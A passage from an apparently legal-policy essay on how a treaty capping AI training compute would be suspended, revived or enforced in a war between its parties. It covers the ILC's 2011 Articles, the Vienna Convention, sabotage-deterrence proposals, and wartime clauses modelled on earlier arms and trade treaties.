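Each of the ten parties has promised every other party to stay below the cap, which makes 45 pairs of states with mutual promises. A and B cannot exceed the cap only towards each other, so both suspend it towards everyone. If a suspension releases both states in a pair, as it ordinarily does, the cap stays in force only between the other eight states, which form 28 pairs.

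D has a defence pact with B, and E has one with A. Each then announces that it is exercising collective self-defence and suspends the cap too. The cap now operates only among the remaining six states, which make up 15 of the original 45 pairs. Two-thirds of the original promises have therefore stopped operating, although most of the parties have neither fought nor suspended anything. In a treaty between A, B and C alone, the first two suspensions would have left C owing the cap to nobody.

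C has objected, so on its view the suspensions are invalid and all 45 pairs still count. The objection preserves C's legal position but does nothing about the models. C has also lost its inspectors in four countries and has to guess from satellite pictures and electricity use what their data centres are doing.

C may well leave the cap too, and it does not need a war to do so. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them except the offender may suspend the treaty for itself. This rule suits arms limits, and it fits a compute cap well because each state accepts the limit on the understanding that the others do. Article 18 of the 2011 Articles keeps this ground available during a war.

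If A's and B's suspensions were somehow lawful, C would have no breach to rely on, but it could plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict what would support such a plea, but says one likely scenario is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. A and B, having suspended the agreement, would pose much the same threat to C. The plea is hard to win, as Ukraine's case suggests, but C would have an argument whether or not the suspensions were lawful.

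D's claim is weaker than B's. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that collective self-defence requires the victim to declare that it has been attacked and to ask for help. D would also have to use force in B's defence and show that the cap hinders that defence. Most of Ukraine's supporters were unwilling to claim that they were using force in Ukraine's defence.

An AI limit could weaken that reluctance, because D would gain the freedom to train. With a million chips, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, and it may want the resulting model for reasons that have little to do with B. However, A could then treat D as an enemy and fire at its data centres. That risk would probably deter a cautious government, but it might not deter one that already expected to be drawn into the war.

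### Why peace does not restore the cap

When the fighting stops on day 42, C asks A and B to return to the treaty. Article 13 of the 2011 Articles provides two ways to do this. Under its first paragraph, the parties can agree to revive a treaty that war has suspended or ended. The International Law Commission gives the example of the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, which gave each victorious Ally six months to tell Italy which of their earlier treaties the Ally wanted to revive. But the war here ended in a ceasefire, so neither A nor B can make that choice for the other, and A has little reason to agree to a revival.

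Article 13(2) lets one state call for the treaty to resume without the others' agreement, but it does not seem to cover suspensions under Article 14, on which both A and B relied. C therefore has to argue that their suspensions ended when the fighting did. A will answer that it is still defending itself, because B's army is on the other side of the water.

Suppose C succeeds anyway and the cap applies again from day 60. The cap restricts training but does not forbid a state to possess or use a model it has already trained. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let states keep running older models, including ones above the cap. Under similar wording, A could try to register its wartime model as an existing system. A has broken no rule by owning that model if its suspension was valid. Otherwise, A owes reparation, which could include deleting the model.

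Deletion would be very hard to verify because a model is a file of numbers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A's engineers could also train a smaller model on the large one's answers, in a run below the cap, and so preserve some of its abilities. If A had published the model during the war, nobody could collect all the copies.

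Even if the Vienna Convention's duty not to obstruct a treaty's resumption applies to a suspension caused by war, A could probably comply with it and still train a model above the cap. One could argue that such training obstructs resumption because it makes the other parties unwilling to return, but if the duty forbade training, suspending the cap would not free a state from anything. A tribunal would more probably use the duty to protect the means of returning to the treaty, for example by forbidding A to burn the chip register or to destroy the inspectors' cameras when no military reason required it.

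The old cap would also affect the states differently after the war. All ten had accepted it before the war, when they knew roughly where each other stood. On day 60, it would forbid C to build what A already has. Returning to the treaty would preserve A's lead, so C might reasonably ask for a higher cap or for one large training run of its own first. If the treaty resumed on those terms, it would permit the kind of model it was written to prevent.

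### When a state calls the AI project itself an attack

So far in this case, A and B have fought over an island, and AI has been only a means of winning. Some writers on AI strategy suggest that a rival's AI project could itself justify force.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to produce superintelligence, a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully, and they might also suffer if the state lost control of it. Hendrycks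 and Khoja concluded that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that critics who object to threats of sabotage mistake self-defence for aggression.

This is a plausible prediction of how frightened governments may talk, but it goes well beyond what most states now accept as law. Article 51 of the Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not a use of armed force. Even states that accept force against an imminent attack would have to explain what attack was imminent while the model was still being trained. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that states do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether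 states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. Such a war would be preventive, and the law gives a state much less room to prevent a future danger than to stop an attack that is about to happen.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) left open whether states should write the red lines for sabotage into international agreements. Scher and colleagues wrote them into a draft treaty later that year. Article XII of the draft cites Article 51 and lets any party take "Protective Actions", up to and including military strikes on AI hardware, against a project aimed at superintelligence. The party must have credible evidence that a state or another actor is carrying out such a project in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council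 must come first. The parties agree in advance that an action meeting these conditions is not aggression.

In the invented case, such a clause would make the dispute harder to settle. B trains its missile detection model above the cap. Because the draft has a presumption about unauthorised development, the other parties must assume that B is aiming at superintelligence. A, which started the war, then has a legal argument for bombing B's data centres, and so does neutral C. B replies that its training was authorised because it had lawfully suspended the cap. Whether a missile strike is aggression then depends on whether the suspension was valid, which depends on who was the defender when the war began.

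The clause would also affect Article 15. If the parties have agreed that A's strike on the data centres is not aggression, A can argue that the rule against aggressors does not apply to it. That argument is only partly convincing, because Charter obligations prevail over other treaties under Article 103, and states cannot set aside the ban on aggression by agreement. A tribunal might treat the clause as B's consent to a strike that met every condition, but it should not let the clause excuse a war that began over an island. The draft's executive council would review each action only afterwards. In an earlier version, *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It, the council also had to report its review to a conference of all the parties. The later draft drops that requirement, which leaves states outside the council with less say about an attack on one of them.

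A treaty made under a threat of war could also be challenged as void. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China threatens war unless the United States stops developing a powerful AI system, and the two countries then make an agreement that mostly limits the American side. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. The United States could later argue that it had never been bound, without relying on Article 14 or a second war. China would reply that it had been defending itself against the AI project. The treaty's validity would then depend on whether an AI project can justify force.

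Threats of force may also become cruder over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A state that can covertly ruin a training run by hacking may avoid an exchange of fire, and with it the question of which treaties the fighting suspends, but it cannot avoid them if missiles are its only option.

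Other writers want governments to rely less on such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look to resilience to deter a conflict over AI. They write about strategy, but resilience would also have a legal effect. A state that could withstand a rival's lead for a few months would find it harder to claim that bombing a data centre was necessary, or that the cap was incompatible with its defence.

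### Would the cap have failed anyway?

One objection to this case is that A and B did not need Article 14. A government that thinks a larger model will save it from defeat will train one, whatever its lawyers say. Ukraine obtained American mines more than six months before it suspended the mine ban. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

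The objection is right about a government in that position, but less persuasive about one that is merely tempted. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the parties to an AI limit could not switch off each other's chips, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If so, a respectable legal excuse weakens the main reason to comply. A can tell its own companies, its allies and C that it is using a right recognised by a UN body. It can also train openly, which matters because a run on 100,000 chips is hard to hide. And because nobody has officially rejected A's excuse, C is less sure that it may impose sanctions.

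Another objection is that a small clash would never justify suspending a compute cap. This is largely correct in law, although the 2011 Articles apply to very small conflicts. Between states, any resort to armed force is enough, and the International Law Commission also meant to include a blockade or an occupation that meets no resistance. But Article 14 requires self-defence against an armed attack, which the ICJ distinguished from a mere frontier incident in *Nicaragua*. In a two-day skirmish, it would also be very hard to show that the cap was incompatible with defence, since a 29-day training run could not affect the outcome.

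If the war over the island had lasted two days, C would therefore have had an excellent case against both suspensions, but no tribunal to take it to. A 7-hour run fits easily into a two-day war, and a government can describe any skirmish as the first of several. The objection shows that most suspensions after a small clash would be unlawful, and a clause that sent disputes to a fast tribunal would make it more useful to C. Without such a clause, the objection would only strengthen C's written protest.

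The most hopeful objection is that fear of the AI itself would restrain both sides. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If A and B reached the same conclusion, each could be legally free to train and still choose not to.

A government holds back from a training run if the harm it expects from losing control of the resulting system is greater than the military gain it expects from the run. War raises the expected gain, sharply for the side that is losing, but does not raise the expected harm.

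The enemy's conduct changes *x* only slightly if the risks of the two runs are independent. Suppose that any very large run has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster for everyone. If B is not training, A's run raises the total risk from zero to 10 per cent. If B is already training, A's run raises it from 10 to 19 per cent. A government that takes a 10-point increase seriously should take a 9-point increase almost as seriously, so B's training is a poor reason for A to train too. It is a better reason if both runs would fail from the same cause, because the second run then adds less risk.

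Fear therefore restrains large leaps but does little to prevent small steps. Dozens of existing models exceed the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft, and none has caused the disaster the draft is meant to prevent. B's generals will not fear a missile detection model slightly above the cap, and A's will not fear one slightly larger than B's. Each step looks safe compared with the last, and the governments may not notice that *x* has become large until they are several steps past the cap and at war.

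Fear may also make a government more willing to attack. A state frightened of its enemy's model has a reason to bomb the data centre, as well as a reason not to build such a model itself. The United States and China took a step towards talking in such a crisis in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In the invented case, A and B could use such a channel on day 3 to tell each other what they were training and why, though neither would have much reason to believe the other once the inspectors had gone.

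## Treaty terms that would settle the dispute in advance

The treaty in the invented case had no provision on armed conflict, so A and B could each rely on Article 14. Their negotiators could have prevented much of the dispute by including one, because under Article 4 of the 2011 Articles a treaty's own provisions on armed conflict take priority over the Article 6 factors and the annex.

Such provisions can replace several of the ILC's default rules. Article 14 does not override terms designed for war, so a clear wartime clause would defeat most claims to suspend the treaty under that article. Article 11 does not extend a suspension to the whole treaty if the treaty provides otherwise. Even the rule against aggressors can be displaced, since the ILC accepts that a treaty may set its own rules for an aggressor's notice. If a carelessly drafted clause let any party at war suspend the cap, an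 aggressor could use it too, and Article 15 might not stop it.

Two states can also agree on terms after the fighting starts. Article 8 confirms that states at war keep their capacity to make treaties, and enemies do conclude armistices and exchange prisoners, sometimes through a neutral state. But by then each government knows which terms would help it win, whereas in peacetime it has to allow for the possibility that it will be the one under attack.

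Negotiators have six main options, and they can combine them.

| Term | Treaty with a similar term | Effect in a war between parties | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stays in force | Hague Convention on cultural property, 1954 | Binds both sides | The victim may have to choose between its defence and the treaty |
| No withdrawal until the war ends | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Neither side can leave during the war | States may leave early or never join |
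| Security exception | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | Frees either side if it can plead security | Helps the aggressor as much as the victim |
| Suspension of named obligations | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Frees both sides from part of the treaty | Checks that continue may expose military secrets |
| Waiting period | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 (for withdrawal) | Delays lawful training | Hurts whichever side needs a new system sooner |
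| Fast ruling by a standing body | Chemical Weapons Convention (for inspections) | Gives each side only what it can justify | The aggressor may also have a good case |

### Keeping the limit in force

The simplest clause would apply the limit in war as well as in peace. The 1954 Hague Convention, which protects monuments, museums and other cultural property, covers occupations that meet no resistance and any armed conflict between its parties, "even if the state of war is not recognized" by one of them. This wording is useful because governments often avoid calling their conflicts wars. A compute cap with the same wording would bind A and B whatever they called the fighting.

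Even with this clause, B could still suspend the cap if A seriously breached it first, because Article 18 preserves the other grounds for suspension. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could keep B bound even then. That might be right for a ban on superintelligence, since a second project would add to the danger, but it would be a bad rule for a cap meant mainly to keep two rivals level.

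An absolute rule would disadvantage B, which could not lawfully train its missile detection model. The Hague Convention on cultural property lets an army set aside some of its duties when military necessity imperatively requires it. Governments that would not accept an absolute rule for museums are unlikely to accept one for a technology they think could decide a war.

### Delaying withdrawal until the war ends

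Like the mine ban treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a warring state bound until the conflict is over, but it requires 12 months' notice instead of six. With a similar clause, neither A nor B in the invented case could leave during the fighting, and nobody would have to decide which of them was the aggressor. The clause should cover suspension as well as withdrawal, as Ukraine's case shows.

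A longer notice period makes the clause more effective. If a state gives a year's notice because it fears an invasion, and the invasion comes in the eleventh month, the state is still bound by the treaty. An attacker that wanted to leave the treaty before striking would have to give notice a year ahead, which would warn its victim.

Both treaties delay withdrawal during any armed conflict, including one with a state outside the treaty. This would be a serious problem for a great power, since great powers are often at war. A war with Iran, for example, could prevent the United States from leaving an AI treaty with China. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting the delay to wars between parties to the treaty.

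### A security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in time of war or another international emergency. No trade panel had interpreted this exception before 2019, according to *Security Exceptions* (2025), the Jean Monnet Program's teaching materials on trade law. If the words "which it considers" cover the whole exception, a government can release itself from the treaty by saying that its security requires it.

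Ukraine brought the first case to test this. From 2014 Russia restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Central Asia through its territory. It made lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus and banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September 2016, arguing that Russia was punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that a state alone decides what its essential security interests are and what it must do to protect them.

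The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the report of the three-member panel, divided the exception into parts:

- **Whether there is a war or emergency.** The panel decides this for itself. It found that an emergency had existed since 2014, citing sanctions against Russia and a General Assembly resolution that recognised an armed conflict.
- **What the state's essential security interests are.** The state generally decides, but it must act in good faith. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest.
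- **Whether the measure is necessary.** The state decides this too, but the measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests.

The panel ruled for Russia, although Russia had said very little about which interests it was protecting. It found Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the emergency was so close to open war. A state has to explain its interests more fully when the situation is further from armed conflict.

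The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. A tribunal can therefore rule on a wartime exception without naming an aggressor, but its ruling may then favour one. The state that won this case was the one whose aggression the General Assembly deplored three years later.

A compute cap with the GATT exception would probably not restrain its parties in a war between them. A and B are plainly at war, and training a model to detect missiles, or a much larger model, is a plausible way for either to protect itself. The panel's standard would rule out training only if a government used the war as a pretext for something unrelated, such as a commercial chatbot. The panel also requires less explanation from a state at war, which is a poor rule for a cap because war is when the other parties most need to know what a state is training and why.

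Negotiators could instead leave out "which it considers" and allow only measures that are necessary, as in the treaty clauses the ICJ applied in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*. A tribunal could then ask whether an existing or smaller model would be enough. But the government would have to disclose evidence it wants to keep secret in wartime, and it might ignore a ruling against it. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a comment on a trade law blog, predicted that the United States would probably not comply if it lost a case over its own national security tariffs.

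The procedure was also slow. The panel issued its report almost two years and seven months after Ukraine's complaint. In that time, A's chips could perform about 3,200 times the computation that the cap allows for one training run.

### Suspending some obligations and keeping others

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for a partial suspension. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. If one of these countries went to war and judged that the war affected its naval defence, it could notify the others and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended.

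Two obligations continued. The state could not turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships or take over warships that its yards were building for another country. Both were quick ways to enlarge a navy, so a state at war would have been tempted to use them. The states outside the war had to consult on temporary changes among themselves, and if they could not agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too. After the war, all the parties would meet to decide what to change.

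This clause settles several questions that the 2011 Articles leave open, but no war between the parties tested it. Japan used the treaty's ordinary termination provision in peacetime, giving notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

An AI treaty could divide its obligations similarly. During a war, a party might be allowed to exceed the cap for a named defensive system, exclude the enemy's inspectors and ignore the enemy's veto over training. It would still have to obey the ban on superintelligence, record every large training run and keep the resulting models from spreading. The AI treaty should not follow the Washington treaty in letting a state decide for itself whether the war justifies the suspension.

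Keeping the monitoring running is especially important, because a state is more likely to drop the checks than the limit. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers but stopped the inspections and data exchanges that helped the United States check that it did.

Equipment can sometimes do the monitoring without a foreign inspector on site. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues. A data centre could have similar equipment that keeps its records under seal until a ceasefire, so that the enemy learns nothing useful during the war. But Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so for now somebody would have to be on site. A neutral country may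 hesitate to send its citizens to a building that the enemy wants to bomb.

The clause should also cover the return to peace. It could end the suspension a fixed number of days after a ceasefire and require each state to declare its wartime models and hand them over or delete them. Otherwise A could keep its wartime model while the treaty still forbade C to build one.

### A waiting period and a fast ruling

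Notice periods are common in treaties, though usually for withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year. The four months that Finke recommends for a compute cap is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

A wartime suspension would need a much shorter wait. If the treaty in the invented case required 14 days, A would give notice on day 3 and could start its 29-day training run on day 17. The earliest it could lawfully finish would be day 46, four days after the ceasefire. B would also have to wait 14 days to train a model that takes only hours, while A's missiles kept getting through.

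The wait could therefore depend on the size of the run. A state might wait two days to train a model slightly above the cap and a month to train one a hundred times larger. Small defensive systems would be ready in time to be useful, and the other parties would have longer to object to the runs that worry them most.

A waiting period achieves more if somebody uses it to reach a decision. No well-known arms treaty has a body that rules on wartime suspensions, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has an Executive Council that can act within hours on another matter. If one party demands a surprise inspection of another, the Council has 12 hours to stop it by a vote of three-quarters of its members. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. Scher and colleagues modelled their own surprise inspections on this procedure but reversed the default, so that an inspection goes ahead only if their council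 agrees by consensus.

A similar body for an AI treaty could ask each state what system it needs, why its existing models are not good enough, how much computation training would take and when the system would be ready. It would not have to decide who started the war. Members at war, or allied to a state at war, should not vote. The treaty would also have to set a default in case the body missed its deadline for deciding, perhaps allowing small training runs and refusing large ones.

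In the invented case, the body would probably let B train its missile detection model. A could make the same request, and if its need was real, the body would have to grant that too. The victim would therefore lose the advantage that Articles 14 and 15 were meant to give it. But each state would have permission for only one limited run, rather than being free to train whatever it liked, which is a better result than the 2011 Articles are likely to produce when nobody can agree on who the aggressor is. The treaty could restore some of the victim's advantage by cancelling a state's permission if the Security Council or a large majority of the General Assembly later named it the aggressor.

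### What the proposed AI agreements provide

None of these wartime terms appears in the two proposals that deal with exit in most detail. The draft by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely, but a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Agreement", had jeopardised its supreme interests. Cold War arms treaties used the same formula. It fits the invented case poorly, because a war over an island is unrelated to AI, but the withdrawing state itself decides whether events meet the test.

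The draft's withdrawal article does not mention suspension and does not delay withdrawal during a war. A state could give notice on the first day of a war and leave a year later if it had surrendered or disabled its large groups of chips. Even after it left, the other parties could still use force against a superintelligence project on its territory. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or move important data centres to third countries. In a war, either state could also use its switch as a weapon, for example to disable the other's air defence software on the first day.

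MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a way to "avert military conflict by supplying feasible alternatives", such as verification, dispute resolution and orderly withdrawal. The draft does not explain how the cap would operate if two parties fought over something else, perhaps because it treats war mainly as something the agreement should prevent or, as a last resort, as a way to enforce it.

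The draft contains parts of a fast procedure. When delay would be a security risk, the head of its technical body can change the computation limits at once, for up to 30 days. In principle, this could give a state under attack a temporary exception. But the United States and China could each veto the change. The draft's council must also reach consensus to find a violation, so it could not rule against either country in a war between them.

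Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years. They would use that time to agree on when to relax the cap. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, but the recommendation has no separate rule for war. Finke also leaves open what should happen if the other parties reject a withdrawal as illegitimate.

Governments are not close to negotiating these terms. In early October 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

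### Would states still join?

The main objection to strict wartime terms is that states will refuse to accept them, a worry Kolb raised in the Lieber Institute's article on the mine ban. Finke similarly expects states to be more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

Past treaties give the objection some support. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted several nuclear arms treaties that let them leave at a few months' notice. No nuclear-armed state has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which delays withdrawal in wartime, but that treaty would also require them to give up their nuclear weapons, which is reason enough to stay out. The Geneva Conventions also delay withdrawal until peace returns, and every state has joined them. States seem willing to accept limits on wartime withdrawal when the treaty's rules put them at little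 military disadvantage. A compute cap might put them at a large one, or they might fear that it would.

Partial suspension would give a government less reason to stay out of the treaty, or to leave when a neighbour becomes threatening, because it would know it could lawfully train a missile detection model if attacked. The government would give up less by joining than Ukraine did when it joined the mine ban.

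Partial suspension is less useful to a government that wants to prepare before an attack. Finland left the mine ban in peacetime because it wanted to stockpile mines before any invasion, and a right to start making them afterwards would not have satisfied it. Small AI models are different because a state that already has the chips can train one within hours of being attacked. A larger model could take several weeks to train, so a state that expected to need one would want to finish it before the war. A clause that applied only once the fighting had started would give that state little reason to stay in the treaty.

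Partial suspension would also fail to satisfy a government that believed only a far more powerful model could save it. The treaty could raise the wartime limit on training runs to keep such a government in, but it would then permit more dangerous systems when states have the strongest reasons to rush. If the treaty is meant to prevent an uncontrollable AI, that danger is too great, and negotiators should accept that some states may stay out. A higher limit does less harm in a treaty meant mainly to keep rivals level, provided that both sides can use it and the monitoring continues.
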